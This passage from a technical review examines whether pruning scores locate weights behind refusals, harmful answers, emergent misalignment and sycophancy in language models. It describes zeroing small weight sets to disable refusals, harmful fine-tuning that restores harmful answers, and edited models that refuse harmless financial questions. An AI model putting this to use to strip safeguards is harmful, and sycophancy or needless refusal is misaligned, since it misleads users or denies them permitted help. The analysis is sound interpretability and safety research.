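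The general benchmarks differ, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable. Still, subtracting general-ability weights makes a large difference here, while switching from SNIP to Wanda makes hardly any. This agrees with a footnote where Wei and colleagues say they used only SNIP for the set difference because it did slightly better than Wanda in early experiments, though they give no figures.

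Comparisons without subtraction may also understate the differences between scores. Qi and colleagues found a small gap between Wanda and SNIP when they added noise to the top-ranked weights, but many of those weights were probably general-purpose ones that both scores rank highly. Removing the shared weights first might widen the gap or close it.

A crossed experiment would be more informative if it included magnitude. With p smaller than q, a set difference on magnitude selects a band of fairly large weights, such as those between the top 2% and the top 5%, without using any data. If zeroing that band removed refusals with about the same loss of general ability as Wanda with a set difference, Wanda's success would have little to do with refusal data. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* leaves comparisons with magnitude and random weights to future work.

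## Whether some behaviours are separable and others are not

A score can find behaviour-specific weights only if the model has them. Training rewards good predictions and does not require arithmetic or refusals to have their own weights. If a behaviour uses the same weights as ordinary language, magnitude, Wanda, SNIP and the Fisher diagonal will all fail on it, with or without a preservation set. On this view, the success of a search depends more on whether training has given the behaviour separate weights than on which score is used.

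To test whether only some behaviours are separable, one would keep the method fixed and change the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues come closest to this, applying signed SNIP scores and a set difference to harmful answers, factual recall and several related abilities, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### Harmful answers

Models trained to refuse harmful requests rarely answer them, so Orgad and colleagues tested the models under attacks that get past refusals. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a high score required specific, relevant information as well as willingness to help.

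In the hardest of the main tests, where the models could barely refuse, the average score was 0.79 for Llama and about 0.65 for the two Qwen models. Zeroing a tiny set of weights cut this score by 82% in Llama, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five points. The edited models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable instructions. These figures come from the best of many settings, on prompts from the same collection as the target set. Against five further kinds of attack, mostly with prompts from other collections, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

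Two controls test whether the choice of weights to remove matters. For the first, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights from the same matrices, matched to the selected ones in number and magnitude. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the number, magnitude and location of the selected weights don't explain the effect of removing them. This is a weak control, however, because most individual weights in a large model have little effect.

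The second, more demanding control leaves the top-ranked weights alone and removes the same number from just below them. This also made harmful answers rarer, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was largest under the strongest attack and in the Qwen models. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. So the ranking is informative even among the highest-scoring weights.

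The selected weights aren't specific to one type of harm either. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one type, such as malware, and tested the edited model on another, such as privacy violations, after removing examples that belonged to both. The edit reduced harmful answers for almost every pair of types.

Editing slightly reduced the models' general abilities. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning benchmarks fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined most, partly because the edited models had become more cautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. In Llama, then, the weights behind harmful answers were also involved in producing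 a large class of harmless ones, which none of the standard benchmarks showed.

### Recognising and explaining harm

A model can also refuse a harmful request, explain why it is harmful, or answer yes or no when asked whether it is harmful. Both models tested could still explain the harm after losing the ability to produce harmful answers, though less well. A judge's rating of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

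Orgad and colleagues then tried to remove the ability to detect harm. In Llama they found no selective edit, because detection, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the text declined together as they removed more weights. They report a selective edit in Qwen2.5-14B, but the edited model answered "no" to practically every question, whether the request was harmful or not, and its average on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 66% to 51%. Before the edit, the model had said "yes" to 99% of harmful requests, so nearly every response in the target set was probably a "yes". The signed score may therefore have found weights that favour that word, which could also explain part of the benchmark drop, since one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. If so, the result reflects a fault in the target set and is little evidence about how the model detects harm.

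### Factual recall

The most important contrast is with factual recall. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 trivia questions, used the answers as the target set and repeated the procedure over many cut-offs. In all three models, trivia accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the ability to produce harmful answers. They conclude that separability depends on the capability and that the method doesn't guarantee it, though they don't claim that harmfulness is the only separable capability.

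The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has three weaknesses.

The right ability to compare against depends on the target behaviour. A harmful answer needs facts, and the classifier gives higher scores to specific information, so a model that has forgotten facts should score lower even if recalling facts and answering harmfully use different weights. Answering from a supplied text would be a fairer comparison. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues hurt recall of stored facts much more than answering from a supplied text, so recalling facts is at least partly separable from reading.

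The target answers also came from the model itself, whereas the harmful answers came from an altered copy. Signed scores tend to cancel out on text that a model wrote itself. This can't be the whole reason, because the model also wrote the explanations of harm, and there the same kind of edit cut Llama's rating from 4.6 to 1.2 while barely changing trivia accuracy.

Finally, factual recall consists of many thousands of associations, and a short list of weights is unlikely to hold them all. A single kind of fact may still be separable. The edit by Merullo and colleagues impaired recall of rare kinds of fact the most and barely affected common ones, such as a country's largest city.

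### What training changes

If training makes a behaviour separable, separability should grow as training proceeds. Orgad and colleagues used published checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. At each stage, they measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without losing more than five points of trivia accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour one answer over another.

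| Stage | Reduction in harmful answers | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 70% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The right-hand column is more informative, because an edit can make harmful answers rarer simply by making the model refuse more. After supervised fine-tuning, much of the apparent separability came from increased refusal. After DPO, the edit damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. The three models in the right-hand column also started from similar levels of harmfulness, between 0.60 and 0.64, whereas the starting levels for the left-hand column ranged from 0.28 to 0.70.

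Other models fit the pattern. The reduction was 92% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for its base version. It was only 12%, with refusals disabled, for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B is an apparent exception at 94%, but it already refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases, so its training data probably included refusals. Separation also depended on size. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with damage to other abilities at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

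This evidence does not isolate the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before, and no comparison model went through the same preference training without the examples about harm. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is missing.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can concentrate a behaviour, although the training was designed to do so. The method alternates between cutting connections inside a model and retraining it to recover the behaviour. In tests that ended with 16 connections or fewer, this gradual method kept an accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.450 for cutting in five stages and 0.026 for cutting all at once. Retraining without cuts didn't concentrate the behaviour, and the effect was specific to the targeted behaviour. Ordinary safety training makes no such cuts, so it would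 have to concentrate harmful answers in some other way.

### Emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects. They removed the selected weights before the narrow training, then asked the trained model eight open-ended questions. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training.

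Removing the weights reduced such answers in all three models and all three subjects: medicine, extreme sports and finance. Removing weights chosen with one subject often reduced such answers in another. Removing random weights had no effect, and removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so the two kinds of misbehaviour seem to depend on different weights.

An edit that stopped the model from learning would produce the same result. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the edited models on the narrow subject, with the same prompts they had used to compute the scores. The models gave bad advice there as readily as unedited ones. They had still learned the behaviour, but the edit had kept it from spreading beyond that subject. This is about as fine a separation as anyone has reported with these scores.

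### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues applied nearly the same method to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their target set had 512 cases in which the model gave in to the user, and their preservation set had 256 neutral factual questions and 256 general instructions. Before choosing 1,000 weights, they converted the target scores to percentile ranks within each matrix, which spreads the selection over the matrices roughly in proportion to their size. The result therefore can't show whether sycophancy is concentrated in particular layers.

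On new questions, the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's fell from 51% to 29%. The effect carried over to a dataset not used in the selection and to different kinds of pressure. When users pushed back after Llama had answered, the rate fell from 85% to 49%. Choosing random weights instead, matched for matrix and magnitude, had almost no effect. Most scores on general tests stayed within a few points of the original. The largest losses were in Qwen, which dropped nearly four points on both a broad knowledge test and a coding test.

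The edit also made the models less likely to accept good corrections. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer suggested by the user | 5.59 / 3.63 | 16.37 / 9.42 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 / 2.86 | 24.86 / 18.72 |

In Llama, the useful influence fell by 53% and the harmful one by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the useful influence fell by 25% and the harmful one by 42%. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

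The overlap between weight lists supports the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, and 30–39% of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, while a list chosen for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy list by only about 1%.

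The two tendencies also go together in unedited models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

It is too early to call sycophancy inseparable from useful updating, because the preservation set contained no corrections from reliable sources and so couldn't protect the weights the model uses to accept them. Adding such corrections would be a simple test. If sycophancy still fell by a third and the model still accepted reliable corrections, the entanglement would have come from the choice of data.

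"Sycophancy" also covers more than one behaviour. The edit had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or uncritical support for a user's side in personal disputes. This limits comparisons with *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which used a trained classifier to trace sycophancy to about 3% of the neurons in two models and then retrained only those neurons. That share is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the share of weights that Shapira and colleagues removed, but the 3% figure depends on a cut-off the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how compact the behaviour is.

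### Personas, memorised text and reasoning

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each weight by its magnitude times the average activation on examples of a persona, then kept the highest-scoring weights in each row and removed the rest. For Llama-2-13B they used the Myers–Briggs types, which sort people by four either-or traits. The sets of kept weights for introverts and extroverts differed in 1.34% of positions, and the resulting models behaved differently. For two of the other traits, the opposing sets differed in only about 0.75% of positions, and models meant to show one type often drifted into a neighbouring one.

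Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model encodes some traits more strongly than others. But their basic score is close to Wanda's, so any two datasets would give nearly the same list of weights. A score that includes the loss might separate the traits that theirs could not. Until someone tries it, it is unclear how separable personas are.

The edit that Merullo and colleagues used to suppress memorised text separated it from some abilities better than from others, even within one benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of many subjects, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on the mathematics questions but stayed at about 26% on the computer science questions.

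With the caveats above, the behaviours run roughly from separable to entangled as follows:

| Behaviour | What else weakened | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of misalignment after narrow training | Usually little; coding in one case | Near the separable end |
| Harmful answers in larger, safety-trained models | Instruction following, harmless advice on nearby subjects | Mostly separable |
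| Mathematical word problems (MathNeuro) | Little on multiple-choice tests; long answers on other subjects remain untested | Probably separable |
| Memorised text | Arithmetic and rare facts | Separable from logical reasoning only |
| Sycophancy about facts | Acceptance of good corrections | Separable from general ability, entangled with its closest relative |
| Factual recall | Harmful answers | Entangled in the one direct test |
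| Detection of harm in Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia accuracy and coherence | Entangled |

### No separate subspace for safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about safety. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and split it into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. They treated the top directions as a candidate safety subspace.

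They then trained the safe model further on mathematics problems, harmful examples or a mixture of the two. The changes from harmful training did not fall inside the subspace more than the changes from mathematics did, which suggests that the subspace is not specific to safety. Keeping only the part of a change inside the subspace made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equal part along random directions, but the advantage could be small. In Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness was 3.66 on a five-point scale, against 3.56 for random directions.

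Removing the subspace from the mixed training didn't help either. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random directions, and mathematical ability fell faster. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the changes. In several models, the greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics. If safety had its own region, harmful training should overlap most with safety training, since one undoes the other. The results held in five Llama and Qwen models, and also when the safety training used only DPO.

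Several differences could reconcile this with the findings of Orgad and colleagues.

One is the method used to choose the subspace. The subspace contains the largest changes from safety training, with nothing subtracted for general ability, so it resembles a target list without a preservation list. Wei and colleagues separated refusals from general accuracy fairly well when they subtracted the main directions on general text, so working with subspaces does not in itself prevent separation.

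This analysis could also easily miss a sparse set of weights of the kind that Orgad and colleagues found. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, 0.001% is 168 weights. Even if safety training had moved each of them 30 times as far as each of the others, they would account for less than 1% of the total squared change, and directions ordered by size of change would mostly describe the other weights.

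The two papers also use "safety" to mean different things. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for whatever safety training changes, which may include tone and helpfulness as well as refusals. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that produce harmful answers when the model doesn't refuse, and they found that producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm depend on largely different weights. This difference can't fully explain why their results differ, because both groups judged their edits partly by how harmful the model's answers were.

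Model size is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Ponkshe and colleagues used models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and at those sizes Orgad and colleagues also found either no separation or separation with drawbacks.

These differences mean the papers don't contradict each other. Ponkshe and colleagues give good evidence against filtering new training through the largest directions of safety training, but their results don't show whether a small, scattered set of weights supports harmful answers.

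### Telling a weak score from an entangled model

A search can fail because the score missed the right weights or because the behaviour has no separable weights. A direct way to test which is to learn the selection instead of using scores. Each weight gets a switch, and an optimiser adjusts the switches to damage the target behaviour while keeping general ability intact. BalancedSubnet, one of the methods Merullo and colleagues compared, already does this for memorised text. If learned switches could selectively remove factual recall where signed SNIP failed, the score would be the cause of the failure. If they also failed on fresh examples, no matter how many weights they could remove, entanglement would be the better explanation.

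An optimiser can fail to find a suitable set of weights even when one exists, so the test needs a case with a known answer. Researchers could teach a model a new behaviour while allowing only 1,000 known weights to change, then check whether each score and the learned switches recover those weights. If a method fails this check, its results can't support any claim about entanglement. Repeating the exercise while the new behaviour shares more and more of its weights with an existing one would show how much overlap is possible before each score stops working.

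Testing the claim about training requires a different experiment. Two copies of one checkpoint would get the same amount of preference training, one with examples about harmful requests and the other with harmless preferences in their place. If harmful answers became separable only in the first copy, the content of the training, not just its length, would be responsible.

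## Whether the selected weights are the behaviour's own

Suppose zeroing 1,000 weights stops a model from refusing and does little other damage. Those weights may be the part of the model that produces refusals, or they may be one of many sets whose removal would disrupt refusals. Zeroing a single set can't show which is true. Repeating the search with other data or other methods, and training the model further, provide better evidence.

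### Repeating the search on new data

If a behaviour has weights of its own, searches that use different examples should find roughly the same ones. Christ and colleagues checked this for MathNeuro in Llama 3.2 1B by drawing two random samples from the same mathematics and general datasets and comparing the weights it selected with each. With 100 or more examples per sample, about 95% or more of the weights were the same, whatever the cut-off.

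In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li and colleagues ran a harder test with data from different sources. They argue that if a model has a genuine safety region, its location shouldn't depend on the dataset used to find it. Earlier studies had mostly tested the effect of altering the region, not whether different datasets identify the same one.

For SNIP and Wanda, they used ten datasets of 128 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal. One was the dataset Wei and colleagues had used, and the other nine came from a different collection. They made similar comparisons with SafeNeuron, which selects whole rows or columns, and NLSR, which trains a LoRA correction on each dataset and selects its largest entries. The ranges below cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. Overlap again means the share of all listed weights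 that appear on all ten lists.

| Method | Overlap of ten lists | Overlap after subtracting general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They also tried SafeLayer, which looks for a run of consecutive layers. They confirmed that some middle layers begin to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, but they couldn't reproduce the step that determines where the run ends. In Llama 2, the candidate end points ranged from layer 16 to layer 29, depending on the dataset.

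Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that doesn't depend on the dataset. Such a region may not exist, its edges may be blurred, or other parts of the model may take over when it is frozen. They present this as a finding about consistency and don't dispute that the methods can change a model's behaviour.

The overlaps are better than they look. Ten random lists of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, and the measure is strict because a weight must be on all ten lists to count. If each list had a common core of 80% and another 20% that appeared on no other list, the overlap would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29, which is SNIP's figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat at a cut-off of 1%. By the same calculation, lists with a common core of 95%, as consistent as MathNeuro's, would score only 0.66.

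Most of the disagreement may also come from changing the source of the data. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and tracked the overlap after subtraction. The last dataset lowered the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same collection as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the other collection. MathNeuro's 95% comes from a comparison within the same sources, so it does not test the harder case of repeatability across sources.

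The selected weights also partly reflect the subject of the requests. Li and colleagues made separate datasets for five subjects, including drugs and cybercrime, again with short refusals as the responses, so the behaviour was the same throughout. The more similar two subjects were in meaning, the more their lists of selected weights tended to overlap. The correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.74–0.77 for Wanda and 0.51–0.68 for SNIP, though with only ten pairs of subjects the SNIP result was not statistically significant in the smaller model. The stronger correlation for Wanda fits its reliance on channel activity.

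### Why a repeatable list can be uninformative

Repeatability is a poor way to choose between scores. Magnitude would always score highest, because it doesn't use the data and so selects the same weights every time. Wanda's ranking follows magnitude closely, which gives it much of the same stability. Wanda's lists overlapped more than SNIP's in all four models, but more of that overlap disappeared after subtraction, so the higher overlap doesn't mean Wanda is better at finding refusal weights.

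MathNeuro already removes general-ability weights from its lists, so magnitude alone can't explain their 95% overlap. But both searches use the same weights, and each channel's activity probably changes very little between two samples of 100 word problems.

In the earlier example, a channel is 20% more active on mathematics than on general text, and only weights with mathematics scores between 1 and 1.2 survive subtraction. If a new sample raises the channel's activity on mathematics by 1%, weights that used to score between 0.99 and 1 also qualify. If the scores are evenly spread, the list grows by about 5%. An overlap of around 95% is therefore unsurprising if channel activity is repeatable to within about 1%, whether the channel carries information about arithmetic, digits or the layout of word problems.

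A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to two datasets without mathematics, such as recipes and news reports. If the resulting lists of weights also overlapped by 95%, the figure would not be evidence about mathematics in particular. Comparing lists made from two collections of mathematics problems would also help.

It is better to compare the effects of removing the weights than to compare the lists themselves, because two lists that share only half their weights might have the same effect. Li and colleagues could zero the weights in each of their ten lists in turn and measure refusals and general ability. Orgad and colleagues found something similar for harmful answers. Their lists for different types of harm overlapped only partly, but removing the weights in one list usually reduced the other types too.

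### Different weights with the same effect

Orgad and colleagues also report two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, either of which greatly reduces refusals of harmful requests when removed. The larger set has about 2,600 times as many weights as the smaller one, and the two overlap by 0.02%. Removing the larger set cut the refusal rate from 85% to 11%, and removing the smaller one cut it to 6%.

Orgad and colleagues don't define the 0.02% overlap where they report it, so it is unclear how much the sets have in common. Elsewhere they divide the number of shared weights by the number that appear in at least one of the sets. With sets of such unequal size, that measure can't exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.038%, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If 0.02% is instead a share of the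 smaller set, the two have almost nothing in common.

Removing either set of weights disrupted refusals, so neither set can fully replace the other, even if they share almost no weights. If one were a backup for the other, removing either set alone would leave refusals intact. Both sets could be involved in refusing, in which case neither is the sole location of refusals.

The side effects of removing each set suggest that the two sets have different functions. In Llama, explanations of why requests were harmful scored 3.8 out of 5 without the larger set and 3.0 without the smaller one. In Qwen2.5-14B, they scored 2.4 without the larger set and 3.7 without the smaller one. One Qwen explanation, generated with the larger set removed, was that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

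Much of the larger set was also unnecessary. Orgad and colleagues zeroed only the weights from that set in a run of consecutive blocks, and searched for the shortest run that worked as well as the full set. Five of the 32 blocks were enough in Llama, and six of 48 and seven of 64 were enough in the two Qwen models. This is good evidence that refusals depend on something in those blocks. However, the search only looks for a run that works, so it doesn't establish whether weights outside that run would also have been enough.

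The same search gave a different result for the weights behind harmful answers. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues needed 16 consecutive blocks to match the full effect, and the best eight consecutive blocks had almost no effect. In the Qwen models, even half the blocks weren't enough. A short list of weights can therefore be spread across many layers, and its effect can depend on removing weights in many of them together.

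Separate lists of weights also don't imply separate abilities. Removing the weights for explaining harm from Llama made its other responses to harmful requests less coherent, even though those weights were largely distinct from the ones for the other harm-related abilities. Its answers to trivia questions were largely unaffected.

### Freezing the weights during training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training examples are harmless. If refusals depend on certain weights, it seems that freezing those weights should protect the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights in Llama2-7B-chat that ranked highest on refusals and fine-tuning the model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the model then failed to refuse harmful requests.

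| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 100 examples, freezing nearly half the model made no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the original safety mechanism.

This is strong evidence against freezing as a defence, but only weak evidence about where refusals are located, because freezing a weight fixes its value but not its input. If training changes an earlier layer so that a harmful request no longer produces the usual activity, the refusal can disappear even though every weight behind it is unchanged.

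The partial protection with 10 examples is also hard to interpret, because freezing any large part of a model limits what it can learn. Freezing the same number of random weights might have helped as much, but Wei and colleagues don't report that control. Li and colleagues cite two other studies in which freezing did preserve safety, one that froze whole neurons and one that froze the layers selected by SafeLayer, so the result may depend on what researchers freeze and how they train.

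### Training the behaviour back in

Much of the ability to produce harmful answers returned when Orgad and colleagues trained their edited models on 30 harmful examples. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model much about the many subjects in the test, so most of the necessary knowledge must have remained after the weights were removed. Those weights were evidently needed to turn that knowledge into a harmful answer.

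The recovery was incomplete. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to someone with harmful intentions. Unedited models with the same training had a median of 9, while more of the edited models' answers scored between 1 and 4. Some of these answers had the headings and numbered steps of a real answer but no usable content. The usual harmfulness classifier tended to overrate such answers, so the extent of the recovery depends on how one measures it.

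Ordinary training restored less of the harmful behaviour in some models than in others. After fine-tuning on a public collection of harmless instructions, the edited Llama was 88% less harmful than an unedited Llama given the same training. The reduction was 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B.

If the model relearns the behaviour after the selected weights are zeroed, the score may still have picked the right weights. Training could have rebuilt those weights or used others instead. Repeating the training with the selected weights held at zero would help to distinguish the two. If the behaviour came back just as quickly, the model would be able to produce it with other weights, even though it had originally used the selected ones.

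Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary in the model as it stands, and the freezing and relearning results do not contradict this. But necessity is not enough to show that freezing the weights would protect the behaviour, or that deleting them would remove it permanently.

Emergent misalignment is a more encouraging case because the effect of removing the weights survived later training on 5,000 examples of bad advice. But that training rewarded only the narrow bad advice, so it put little pressure on the model to develop another way of generalising from it.

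### Editing a behaviour from somewhere else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) raises a related doubt by testing whether the best place to change a fact is where a model appears to store it. The paper used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model loses the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

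They compared the tracing results with the success of ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer where ROME normally works, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. But that high success rate is also a problem for anyone who uses edits to confirm a location, because if an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is very weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

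Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were clearly related to editing success for only one of them, which had to restore the right answer despite the noise, much as tracing does. Even for that edit, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

Later work has strengthened the objection. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An existing method selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Applying this simple edit to the selected heads worked much better than applying it to random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

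Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched fine-tuning across all the heads, and none of the five separated true answers from false ones especially well. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behaviour such as truthfulness is located.

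This objection applies less directly to zeroing, which can only remove what is already in the model. A trained edit adds a new signal, and a well-chosen signal can change the output from many places. Orgad and colleagues found that zeroing random weights of the same sizes in the same matrices had no effect.

Random heads seemed unimportant until Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit. By analogy, a selected set of weights should be compared with the best set that can be found elsewhere in the model, not a random one. Researchers could exclude the selected weights and let an optimiser choose the same number from the rest. If the new set removed the behaviour just as cleanly, the original set would be one of several that do so. The closest existing control is Orgad and colleagues' removal of the next-ranked weights, which worked less well. This supports the original set, but both sets came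 from the same score, and a different method might find a better alternative.
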